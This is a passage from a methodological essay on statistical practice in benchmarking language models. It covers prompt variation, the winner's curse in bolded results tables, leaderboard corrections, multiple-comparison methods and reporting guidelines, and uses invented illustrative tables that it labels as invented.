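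Alternatively, the study could have used all five templates on every task and executed each program twice instead of ten times. That would take the same 24,000 executions but five times as many generations. It would show more clearly which differences come from the wording and which from the tasks. An improvement that would take less computation is to drop the role prompt, which mostly duplicates the zero-shot prompt, and instead generate those 600 programs under a condition in which the small models write their own strategies.

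Additional wordings help only if they differ enough to test the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends six to ten wordings, and warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the variation while paraphrases that change the task exaggerate it. Researchers should first decide what defines the strategy, such as writing a plan before the code, then vary everything else, such as phrasing and instruction order. Messing treats the choice between direct and chain-of-thought prompting as a separate factor rather than a rewording. For few-shot prompts, the examples should vary too.

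A simple analysis treats each wording as one case. Suppose five chain-of-thought templates produce programs that use on average 95, 97, 98, 99 and 101% of the baseline energy, and five zero-shot templates produce programs that use 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102%. The difference is 2 percentage points in favor of chain-of-thought, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8. The interval includes zero, so the data don't rule out that the strategies are equally good, however many tasks went into each average. A mixed model can use the same data more efficiently, with strategy, model and their interaction as fixed effects, and wording and task as random effects.

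*How many prompts, models, and runs?* illustrates with simulated data why spreading calls over several prompts and models can help more than repeating one call. A coefficient from 0 to 1 measures how well scores carry over to other prompts and models. It was 0.74 for one call to one model with one prompt. Repeating that call five times raised it to only 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

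Adding questions can be a better use of a budget than adding prompt wordings. In Messing's MMLU data, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for only 2.7%. The best plan was to add questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and only then to add prompts. A pilot with a few wordings on a few dozen tasks can show whether a study would gain more from extra tasks or extra wordings.

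### When a narrow claim is enough

A study with one prompt per strategy can still support a sound conclusion about those exact prompts. A team that has already chosen Qwen2.5-Coder and plans to use one of two templates needs to know which works better. Other wordings don't matter to that decision, so the relevant uncertainty comes from tasks, generations and measurement. Prompts are also easy to copy. Ashraf and colleagues took two of their templates from earlier work and published the wording of all four, so others can reuse or test them.

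One prompt can also settle certain general questions. A single clear result is enough to show that some prompt makes a model write more efficient code, or to refute the claim that chain-of-thought always saves energy. The increase for Phi-3-Mini would refute that claim for this template, if it is larger than the noise.

Zhou and colleagues show how to limit a claim to what the sample can support. They calculated that 99 problems were too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about 5 percentage points between their detailed and minimal prompts. They therefore report only that their estimate of how much repeated runs can help was similar under both prompts, and don't claim that prompts have no effect.

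For the running example, a comparable claim would be that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, when given a strategy from GPT-5, rewrote 150 LeetCode solutions into programs whose average energy reading was 0.0003 mWh lower than with the zero-shot prompt. The claim would still need an interval, but developers could see which model, prompt and outside help the result depends on, and anyone working with the same setup could use it.

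## What bolding the best value per column claims

A reader can take the bold 1.7112 to mean that it is the lowest figure in its column, that Qwen2.5-Coder performed best on these 150 tasks, or that Qwen2.5-Coder is the best of these models in general, including on other tasks of this kind. Only the first is always true. The second requires a lead that would not reverse if the outputs were generated and executed again. The third requires a lead that would also survive a different choice of tasks.

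Ashraf and colleagues define bold type as marking the lowest value in each column, including the baseline. In their text, they go further and make claims about programs the models have yet to write. They describe StableCode as "generally the fastest with CoT prompting" and recommend Phi-3-Mini, which has the lowest average memory use under the zero-shot prompt, for situations with limited resources.

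### Winning a column by chance

If five rows are equally good and differ only by luck, each has a one-in-five chance of coming first in any column. The probability that a given row comes first in at least one of four independent columns is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With 12 independent columns, it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%.

The full table in the running example has 12 columns, for runtime, memory and energy under four prompts. Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-3-Mini each have four bold numbers, CodeLlama and StableCode each have two, and the human baseline has none, so every model looks best at something. Chance alone could produce a similar pattern. If all five rows were equal and the columns independent, each row would have 2.4 bold numbers on average, and about a third of such tables would have at least one row with none.

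The columns are not independent, however. Under every prompt, the row with the lowest runtime also has the lowest memory use, and the zero-shot and role prompts mostly produced the same programs. If the best row for memory were always the best row for runtime, there would be eight independent columns, and a given row would be best in at least one with probability 83%. If the role prompt's results also matched the zero-shot prompt's, there would be six, and the probability would be 74%. If all the columns were perfectly correlated, the same row would be best in every column, and the probability would be 20%.

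Correlation therefore makes it less likely that a given row has any bold numbers, and more likely that some row has many. This affects the best evidence in the table, Qwen2.5-Coder's lowest energy average under all four prompts. If its four averages varied independently, one of the four models would have the lowest average in every energy column by luck only about 1% of the time. But if Ashraf and colleagues tested one model after another, a temporary drop in the machine's energy use could have lowered all of Qwen2.5-Coder's averages together, and all four wins would then be due to the same chance event.

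### One baseline in every column

The table repeats the same baseline figures under each prompt, because the human solutions don't depend on the prompt. Any error in the baseline therefore affects every comparison with it. If the human programs happened to get a high energy reading, every model looks better under every prompt.

To see how much this matters, suppose that all 16 energy averages and the baseline vary independently around the same true value. Let u be the probability that another reading is higher than the baseline's. Since the baseline's reading is itself random, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The baseline wins a column if all four models' readings are higher, which has probability u⁴. The probability that it wins none of the four columns is the average of (1 − u⁴)⁴ over all values of u:

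1 − 4/5 + 6/9 − 4/13 + 1/17 = 0.62.

If each column had its own baseline measurement, that probability would be only 41%. The lack of bold numbers in the baseline's energy columns is therefore weak evidence that the models do better than people.

The shared baseline also affects the claim that Qwen2.5-Coder beats the human solutions under every prompt. With four separate baselines, an equally good model would have a one in 16 chance of doing this by luck. With a single baseline, the chance rises to one in five, because the model wins every comparison whenever the baseline's reading is the highest of the five. The probability that at least one of the four models would do so is 38%.

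A finding that one prompt never wins needs the same check. Ashraf and colleagues note that few-shot prompting was not best for any model, and suggest that the more complex input may offset its benefits. But if four equally good prompts are tested on four models, at least one prompt will win nothing 91% of the time. All four can win only if each wins exactly once, which has a probability of 4!/4⁴, or 9%.

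### Counting wins and choosing the contests

Researchers were counting wins long before language models. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed 174 papers from five years of a leading machine learning conference. Depending on the year, up to 9% counted how often each method won, tied or lost, and another 4% to 16% counted only statistically significant wins. An advantage of counting over averaging is that one very good result can't make up for many poor ones. Counting works best when each comparison uses different data, but the columns in the running example use the same 150 tasks.

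Demšar also found that only a few papers a year adjusted for the number of comparisons. A table with five rows contains ten pairs. If all five rows are equally good and a researcher tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 29%. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair must be significant at the 0.5% level. Testing only the best row against the worst doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher has to look at all the rows to find them.

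The choice of columns can change the winner too. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed a comparison of 13 methods that predict how long cancer patients survive. They varied which data sets and performance measure they used, how they handled missing results, and how they combined results across data sets. One way to combine results was to count how often each method came first. Together, these choices gave 288 rankings of the same methods.

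Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others came second. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, reached third place. These are extreme results, and few researchers would try 288 analyses. But when Nießl and colleagues improved one method's rank by changing one choice at a time, 11 of the methods came within one place of their best possible rank, and most needed no more than two changes. The choices of performance measure and data sets affected the ranks most. The methods were not interchangeable, since a simple model using only clinical data came first or second in about half of the rankings. Still, a researcher who picks the columns after seeing the results can put many different rows in bold.

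### The winner's curse

Even if the best model wins, its score is probably too high. Scores depend partly on luck, and the model with the highest score usually had more good luck than bad, an effect called the winner's curse.

With two equally good models, the size of the effect is easy to derive. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is correct in the long run, so the overstatement is half the expected distance. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. The higher score is therefore too high by

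½ × √2 × 0.80 × s = 0.56 × s.

For more than two models, the factor is the expected maximum of that many standard normal values.

| Equally good candidates | Factor | Expected overstatement if the standard error is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.3 points |

A pass rate of 80% on about 180 tasks has a standard error of 3 points. If five equally good models attempt such a benchmark, the bolded score will be 3.5 points above the winner's true pass rate on average. A model's score is unbiased if someone chose the model before seeing the results.

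The overstatement is smaller if the models find the same tasks hard, because they then share part of the luck, and the shared part doesn't affect which model scores highest. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 lowers 3.5 points to 2.5. The overstatement also shrinks if one model is clearly better, because that model would score highest with or without luck.

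For runtime and energy, where lower is better, the winner's figure tends to be too low. The running example's headline value, 1.7112 mWh, is the lowest of 16 averages. If all the programs used as much energy as the human ones, and each average had a standard error of about 0.0006 mWh (0.03% of a reading), luck alone would be expected to produce the reported saving of 0.0010 mWh.

The paper allows only a rough estimate of the actual standard error. Three of the models apparently wrote nearly the same code under the zero-shot and role prompts, yet their average energy under the two prompts typically differs by 0.0009 mWh within a difficulty category. If these differences are independent noise, the standard error over all 150 tasks is about 0.0004 mWh, and luck should account for about 0.0007 of the 0.0010 mWh. Both estimates may be too high, because the differences nearly cancel across categories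 for all three models, which would rarely happen with independent noise.

### Letting each model use its best prompt

Ashraf and colleagues chart each model's lowest energy average against the baseline, which adds a second selection. If four prompts are equally good, the lowest of their averages is expected to be 1.03 standard errors too low, and picking the best model afterward amounts to picking the lowest of all 16 averages.

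If all the programs were equally efficient, each model's best average would still beat the baseline 80% of the time, because the baseline would have the lowest of the five readings only one time in five. On average, about three of the four models would beat the baseline by luck, but only two did in the study. The comparison therefore gives no sign that choosing the right prompt saves energy.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated what happens when one team tries more candidates than another. Every candidate was equally good, with a true score of about 60%. Team B tried three candidates on 500 tasks and reported the best score, while team A tried between 3 and 50 on the same tasks. The simulation repeated each comparison 2,000 times.

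| Candidates tried by A | Overstatement of A's score | A declared the winner | Predicted by counting candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The last column gives the probability that A wins if all candidates are equally good. Each candidate is then equally likely to have the highest score, so when A tries 50 candidates and B tries three, A wins with probability 50/53. The simulated figures are slightly lower, probably because exact ties don't count as wins for A.

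When the teams used separate sets of tasks, the team that tried more candidates won 71% to 88% of the time. A team with 20 candidates beat a team with five 71% of the time, although its share of the candidates would predict 80%. One team may get easier tasks, which raises all its scores together and makes the number of candidates less important.

To reduce the bias, Zhang and colleagues propose choosing candidates on some tasks, scoring them on others, repeating this for several random splits, and averaging the results. In the simulation, this reduced the bias to at most 0.3 points in either direction. In the running example, one could similarly choose each model's best prompt on 75 tasks and report its energy on the other 75. Each split leaves fewer tasks for choosing and for scoring, so the chosen prompt will sometimes differ from the one chosen on the full set.

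Zhang and colleagues also tuned prompts for 11 real models on law and mathematics questions, using two automatic search methods. The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. That reference is the expected score of someone who picks a prompt at random, with slightly higher odds for better prompts. For example, prompts scoring 40% and 30% would get weights of about 52% and 48%. A user who always deploys the best prompt should do better than that, so most of the gap is probably not luck.

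When they compared each method with its own target on new data, the best prompt's reported score was off by only 0.22 points on average, and their own method's estimate by 0.24. These tests chose among 6 to 10 prompts using more than 1,000 questions. The problem can be minor with a short list and a large benchmark, although the simulation shows that it can be much worse when many candidates are equally good.

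### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much the winner's curse affects real leaderboards. They use a version of the bootstrap that draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains:

1. From the benchmark's N tasks, draw m = N^0.9 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all models' results for each task together. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
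2. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. For the model in first place, subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. Do the same for every other place.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
5. Multiply each average by √(m/N), because smaller samples contain more luck, and subtract the result from the score of the model in that place on the real leaderboard.

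The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, tends to correct too little when models are nearly tied. It treats the gaps on the leaderboard as real, so the original leader wins too many of the resamples, even if it led only by luck. Drawing fewer tasks increases the random variation in each resample relative to those gaps.

The same resamples show how uncertain each model's position is. A rank interval is the range of leaderboard positions that are plausible for a model given the data. Xu and colleagues use the middle 80% of a model's positions across the resamples. They then group the models into tiers, starting at the top and adding models to a tier as long as the rank intervals of all its members share at least one position. The first model that doesn't fit starts the next tier. Models in the same tier may differ in quality, but the data are insufficient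 to determine their order.

One analysis covered 173 systems on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified as of February 2026. Two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. Subtracting the estimated correction of 0.90 points gives 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. Both leaders' rank intervals run from 1 to 6. The fourth-place system, 1.8 points behind, could plausibly rank anywhere from 2nd to 13th. The leading tier contains 13 systems.

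That number depends on using 80% intervals instead of the usual 95%. The leading tier has 24 systems with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, using results published between August 2024 and April 2026. The corrections to the top score range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed 1 point on seven benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the leading tier has more than one member. The table shows a selection of these results.

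| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Correction to the top score | Systems in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Retail (simulated customer service) | 114 | 7 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (simulated customer service) | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
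| Tau2 Airline (simulated customer service) | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |

Benchmarks with fewer tasks generally need larger corrections, but the number of tasks isn't the only factor. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom both have 114 tasks and seven systems. On Telecom, the top system scored 98% and is alone in its tier, so luck had little influence on which system won or on its score.

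Xu and colleagues advise developers not to claim a new record unless their lead is larger than the estimated overstatement. In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Their advice is only a rough rule, because the previous record was probably too high as well and both systems attempted the same tasks. A paired comparison of the two systems would better test whether the new one is ahead.

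### Testing the correction

To check their method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, 200 times. They ranked the systems and corrected their scores using one half, then scored the same systems on the other half. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the top score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. For second to fifth place, the correction reduced the error by about half. These errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because halving the number of tasks increases the bias by a factor of about 1.4.

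They also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, so that they knew each system's true score. The correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, while the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. But the typical error of an individual winning score (root mean squared error) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the bias but little of the random error, so a corrected score still needs an interval.

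The split-sample results are the most useful part of the paper for small studies, because each half is a small benchmark. The table shows errors in the top score, in points, averaged over the 200 splits. A negative error after the correction means the method subtracted too much.

| Benchmark | Tasks in the half used for ranking | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 250 | 1.96 | 0.18 |
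| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 159 | 0.24 | −0.61 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 150 | 2.62 | 0.23 |
| LiveBench Coding | 64 | 1.54 | −0.79 |
| Tau2 Retail | 57 | 4.58 | 1.53 |
| Tau2 Airline | 25 | 4.35 | −1.59 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 25 | 7.83 | 3.22 |

With around 150 tasks, as in the running example, the method can remove nearly all of a large bias, but it can also make a nearly unbiased score worse. With 25 tasks, it left an average error of more than 3 points on one benchmark and subtracted 1.6 points too much on another. Studies with so few tasks can use the method to show that the top score is probably several points too high, but not to calculate a better score.

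The correction to the winning score is most likely to be too large when the winner really is better. Xu and colleagues simulated two models that solve 50% and 60% of the tasks on a 500-task benchmark. The winning score was too high by less than 0.01 points on average, but the method subtracted 0.18 points.

The method also needs scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as pass rates. Runtimes and energy readings have no upper limit, so the mathematical guarantees don't cover them, and one very slow program could dominate the resamples. Researchers could apply the method to a capped speed score instead. The method also treats the published answers as fixed, and Xu and colleagues say the effect of generating new answers needs a separate assessment.

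Adding tasks is the more reliable remedy. If the models are nearly tied, the winner's curse shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Reducing the 3.5 points in the earlier example to 1 point would take about 12 times as many, or more than 2,000.

### Defenses of bold type

Bolding the best value can be defended as only a guide for the eye. This defense is stronger for a table with 173 rows, where bolding saves the reader a search, than for a column of five numbers, where the lowest is easy to find. It also requires that the conclusions don't depend on which numbers are bold. In the running example they do, because the claims about which model is fastest or most efficient under which prompt are based on the lowest values. Authors who want to guide the eye could also mark every row that the data can't separate from the best one.

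Another defense is that the benchmark is the whole population of interest. A company may care only about the 150 programs it runs every night. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, so the winner's curse is smaller, but it remains because the generations and executions still vary by chance. If Bjarnason and colleagues had listed their ten identical runs of one agent as ten rows, they would have put the luckiest run in bold. Researchers who use this defense also can't give advice about other tasks.

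Repeating a deterministic measurement always gives the same winner. Instruction counts for fixed programs and correctness tests on saved outputs are nearly deterministic, so the bold number is reliable for those programs on those tasks. But even a perfectly repeatable score can be several points too high as an estimate of how the model will do on other tasks. The corrections that Xu and colleagues calculate, of up to 3.86 points, come entirely from resampling tasks, with every answer held fixed.

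Readers can often judge whether a gap matters in practice, since few people would choose a model to save 0.06% of a program's energy. But they can't tell from the gap's size alone whether it is due to chance. Suppose two models attempt 500 tasks and one scores 1.6 points higher. A table of averages would look the same whether that model solved everything the other did plus eight more tasks, or solved 60 tasks that the other missed and missed 52 that the other solved. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time in the first case and about half the time in the second.

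The best argument for marking a winner is that people have to choose a model. If they know nothing else about the models and all the scores are equally precise, the model with the highest score is the best choice, even when its lead is not significant. But choosing it may gain them very little. In another simulation by Xu and colleagues, two models with true pass rates of 50.0% and 50.5% attempted 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time. The winning score averaged 51.5%, but the winner's true pass rate averaged 50.28%, compared with 50.25% for a model picked at random.

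## A results table that shows its uncertainty

Suppose four models, A to D, attempt the same 50 programming tasks once each and solve 36, 34, 33 and 31 of them. These numbers are invented. A typical paper would print them like this:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| A | **72%** |
| B | 68% |
| C | 66% |
| D | 62% |

A 95% Wilson interval for A's pass rate runs from 58% to 83%, which includes the pass rates of the other three models. But that interval describes only A, so to compare A with B, readers also need to know on how many tasks the two models had different results. Suppose they differed on 12 tasks, with A alone solving seven and B alone solving five.

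If the models were equally good, each of the 12 tasks would be like a coin toss. Twelve tosses split 6–6 23% of the time and at least as unevenly as 7–5 the other 77%, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.77. This is an exact version of McNemar's test, which Baltes and colleagues list among the suitable choices for pass-or-fail results.

The reworked table adds similar comparisons for C and D, also invented. The intervals for A's lead use Bonett and Price's method.

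| Model | Tasks solved | 95% interval | Solved by A alone / by this model alone | A's lead in points (95% interval) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58% to 83% | | | |
| B | 34 of 50 (68%) | 54% to 79% | 7 / 5 | 4 (−10 to 18) | 0.77 |
| C | 33 of 50 (66%) | 52% to 78% | 9 / 6 | 6 (−10 to 21) | 0.61 |
| D | 31 of 50 (62%) | 48% to 74% | 10 / 5 | 10 (−6 to 25) | 0.30 |

A report on these data could say, "Model A solved more of these 50 tasks in a single attempt than any other model, but we cannot tell which of the four models is best on tasks of this kind."

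With so few tasks, the exact test could not have separated even A from D. The smallest p-value possible with a lead of five tasks is 0.06, from a 5–0 split. If A's true lead over B is 4 points and the two models keep disagreeing on 24% of tasks, a study would need about 1,200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

As with runtimes, requiring that two intervals not overlap is too strict a test, especially when both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose that, in another study, one model solves 36 of 50 tasks and a second solves 28, all of which the first also solves. Their intervals, 58% to 83% and 42% to 69%, overlap by 11 points. But only the first model solves the eight tasks on which their results differ, and a split that uneven has a p-value of 0.008.

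If the bars show one standard error instead of a 95% interval, readers can make the opposite mistake, because a small gap between the bars is only weak evidence of a difference. Two such bars of equal length just touch when the scores are two standard errors apart. For independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of each score, so the difference is only 1.41 of its own standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.16.

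Arawjo tested such habits with eight prompts that ask a small model to sort support tickets. Arawjo ran all eight prompts on 120 tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets at random to imitate a small study. Someone who picked the prompt with the highest score would have chosen a suboptimal one 43% of the time. Looking for gaps between standard-error bars would not have helped, because the bars separated only 0.1% of the time.

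The evalstats package, which uses paired intervals corrected for all 28 comparisons, ruled out the worst prompt on 3% of draws with 20 tickets and 97% with 80. It never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws. But it is very cautious. With 20 tickets, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference on only 0.6% of draws, when 5% would have been acceptable. The 97% is probably optimistic for new tickets, because 80 tickets are two-thirds of the set that defines the right answer.

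### Correcting for many comparisons

Holm's procedure is a less strict alternative to the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with 5% divided by that number minus one, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Demšar illustrates the difference between the Bonferroni and Holm corrections with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. Three tuned versions are compared with the default on 14 data sets, giving p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Bonferroni compares all three with 0.017, so only one version is significantly better than the default. Holm compares the second p-value with 0.025, so two versions are significantly better. Holm needs no assumptions beyond Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for tests, although it is easier to explain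 and to show in a diagram.

The number of comparisons also depends on the question. Demšar ranks the versions on each data set and compares their average ranks. If the researcher compares all six pairs, two versions must differ by at least 1.25 ranks, and no pair does. If the researcher planned from the start to compare only each tuned version with the default, there are three comparisons and the required difference falls to 1.16. The best version's lead of 1.18 over the default is then enough.

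In the invented table, no p-value is below 5% even without a correction. A Bonferroni correction for A's three leads would widen their intervals by 22%, so the interval for A's lead over B would run from −13 to 21 points. That correction still assumes that the researcher chose A as the reference before seeing the results.

### Finding the models that could be best

The statistician Shanti Gupta developed subset selection for cases where the best model isn't known in advance. The method keeps every model whose score is within a certain distance of the highest score. This distance is large enough that the set contains the truly best model at least 95% of the time.

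This takes fewer comparisons than testing every pair. The truly best model can drop out only if another model outscores it by more than the allowed distance through luck, so four models require three one-sided comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons gives a distance of 2.13 standard errors. In the example, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 7.5 points, so the distance is about 16 points. All four models are within 10 points of the top score and stay in the set.

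Jason Hsu's method, multiple comparisons with the best, adds an interval for the gap between each model and the best of the others. For model D, the interval runs from about 26 points behind to 6 points ahead. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes Hsu's method as the classical way to identify which models are tied for first. It also develops a version that stays valid if researchers check the results as they come in and stop at any point. That version does not protect against developers who test many variants and disclose only the best.

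*A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) describes another method, the model confidence set. The researcher tests whether all the models are equally good, removes one if the test rejects this, and repeats the process until the test no longer rejects it.

"Best" can also mean different things. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) looks for the smallest set that contains the algorithm most likely to come first on a future data set. That algorithm may not have the highest average, because it could win narrowly on most data sets and fail badly on a few.

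### Rules for marking winners

The marking rules differ more clearly if the table also contains a weak model. Suppose model E solves 22 tasks. A solves 17 tasks that E misses, and E solves three that A misses, which gives a p-value of 0.003. With ten pairs among five models, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, so A and E differ significantly. D solves 14 tasks that E misses, and E solves five that D misses, which gives a p-value of 0.06, so the difference between D and E is not significant.

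| Marking rule | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bold the highest score | A | Hides that B, C or D could be better |
| Bold nothing | No marks | Leaves readers to find out that E is worse than A |
| Bold every model not distinguishable from the best | A, B, C and D | Marks more models when the data are noisier |
| Show tiers | A to D above E | Suggests that D is better than E |
| Show differences from a baseline chosen in advance | A lead and an interval for each model | Doesn't compare the other models with each other |

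Tiers cause trouble because two models can differ from each other even when neither is distinguishable from a third. D is not distinguishable from A or from E, although A and E clearly differ. Demšar discusses the same situation and calls it nonsense to conclude that a method belongs to both groups, since it can't come from two different populations. The data are simply insufficient to place it. A table with tiers should therefore explain that models in different tiers are not always distinguishable.

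A baseline works well for studies that propose a new method or ask whether models improve on human code. Williams recommends choosing a reference and comparing the other models with it. In his example, researchers had chosen one of four classifiers using separate validation data, so the test results did not influence the choice of reference.

Bolding every model that can't be statistically distinguished from the best seems the fairest rule for a general comparison, but it makes weak models easier to bold in noisy studies. On a benchmark with ten tasks, a model that solves four can't be distinguished from one that solves eight. Even if the better model solves the same four tasks and four more, the p-value is 0.125. Researchers could therefore get a mediocre model bolded by testing on fewer tasks.

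The usual reply is that the table must also print the width of the intervals. In the invented table, readers can see that B might be 18 points worse than A, so B is in bold only because the study was too small to rule it out. This works for careful readers, but others will count the bold numbers without looking at the intervals.

A stricter rule removes the incentive. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference matters, such as 5 points, and marks a model as equivalent to the best only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Noisier studies then produce fewer marks, and B, C and D would get none. If a table has room for only one kind of mark, the safest choice for a study this small is to print the intervals and bold nothing.

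### Tests, effect sizes and probabilities

Researchers also disagree about what to report for a single comparison. In 2006, Demšar recommended significance tests to guard against drawing conclusions from chance differences. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), which Demšar co-wrote, argued that machine learning should abandon such tests.

One of their objections is that a p-value doesn't measure what researchers want to know. The 0.77 for A and B is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. The assumption of exact equality is also almost certainly false for any two different models, and a test that fails to reject it doesn't show that the models are equivalent.

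Kalibera and Jones prefer to report the size of an effect, such as the ratio of two runtimes, with an interval. For pass rates, the effect is A's lead of 4 points, with an interval from −10 to 18. The ratio of A's pass rate to B's is 1.06, with an interval from about 0.87 to 1.29.

A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the possible conclusions. Williams describes a version for pass-or-fail results that estimates φ, the long-run share of disagreements that one model wins. If every value of φ is equally likely at first, the 7–5 split gives a Beta(8, 6) distribution and a 71% probability that A is better than B.

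That figure includes even the smallest advantage. Benavoli and colleagues therefore add a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Williams's default rule sets this region at about 0.45 to 0.55 for φ. The analysis then gives a 57% probability that A is better by more than a negligible amount, 25% that the models are practically equivalent, and 18% that B is better. None reaches 95%, so the decision rule selects none of these conclusions.

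| Approach | What it would report for A and B |
|---|---|
| Significance test | Exact p = 0.77, no significant difference |
| Effect size with an interval | A solves 4 points more, 95% interval −10 to 18 |
| Bayesian estimate | A better 57%, practically equivalent 25%, B better 18% |

All three lead to the same decision here, but the effect size is the most useful for a table. It shows how large the difference could be, so readers can judge whether it matters. The Bayesian probabilities depend on a margin below which differences count as negligible, and readers may not agree with the one chosen. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the probability of equivalence would fall from 25% to about 10%.

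The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage in larger studies, where it can support a conclusion of equivalence. Benavoli and colleagues compared ten pairs of classifiers on each of 54 data sets. In 341 of the 540 comparisons, the significance test could not reject equality. The Bayesian analysis classed 74 of these as practically equivalent, using a margin of 1 percentage point, and left the other 267 undecided. Of the 199 significant differences, it confirmed 142 as large enough to matter.

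For a single data set, they chose a prior so that the Bayesian calculation would match the conventional test numerically. The dispute is therefore more about which quantity to report than about the arithmetic. Their 95% decision threshold is as much a convention as the 5% threshold for a p-value.

Whether Bayesian analyses need corrections for many comparisons depends on the model. Williams quotes Andrew Gelman and colleagues, who worry little about false alarms because exact equality is rarely plausible. But their solution is a multilevel model, which pulls the estimates toward each other, so extreme results are less exaggerated. Separate analyses of each pair with flat priors, like the one above, don't reduce exaggeration in this way.

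Statistical significance alone is also a poor guide to whether a result will replicate. In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) calculates that a result with a p-value just below 0.05 has only about a 50% chance of being significant again in an identical study with new data. For a p-value of 0.01, the chance is about 75%.

### What guidelines require

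Baltes and colleagues' guidelines for software engineering studies with language models (2025, last revised June 2026) separate requirements from recommendations. They require researchers to justify their benchmarks and metrics, and to report latency if it can affect the outcome. Researchers who compare models on latency must also describe the infrastructure they used.

Most of the statistical advice is only a recommendation. Researchers should repeat experiments, report measures such as standard deviations or confidence intervals, and compare models with suitable tests and effect sizes. They should also justify the number of repetitions, for example with a power analysis. A study could therefore meet every statistical requirement and still print the table with only 72% in bold.

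Arawjo criticizes the guidelines for suggesting bootstrap comparisons, which are unreliable for small samples, and for asking for agreement between human and AI judges without explaining how to include it in the analysis. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. Their agreement with human raters was "substantial" by a common standard. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference in the models' scores was no longer significant.

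The machine learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist, and *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduces its item on statistics. Under this item, authors should answer "yes" if they provide error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should state which sources of variation the error bars include, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

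Authors may also answer "no" if they explain why. An unofficial copy of the instructions, *paper information checklist*, gives the example that error bars would require too much computation. That reason can apply to generating new outputs, but not to an interval across tasks, which needs only results the researchers already have. Williams also points out that the item mainly covers error bars for each algorithm, not paired comparisons. The intervals in the third column of the reworked table would satisfy the item without showing whether A is better than B.

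### How many papers comply

Recent counts differ because they cover different kinds of papers and practices:

- Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025, in which 64% reported a single pass without controlling for randomness.
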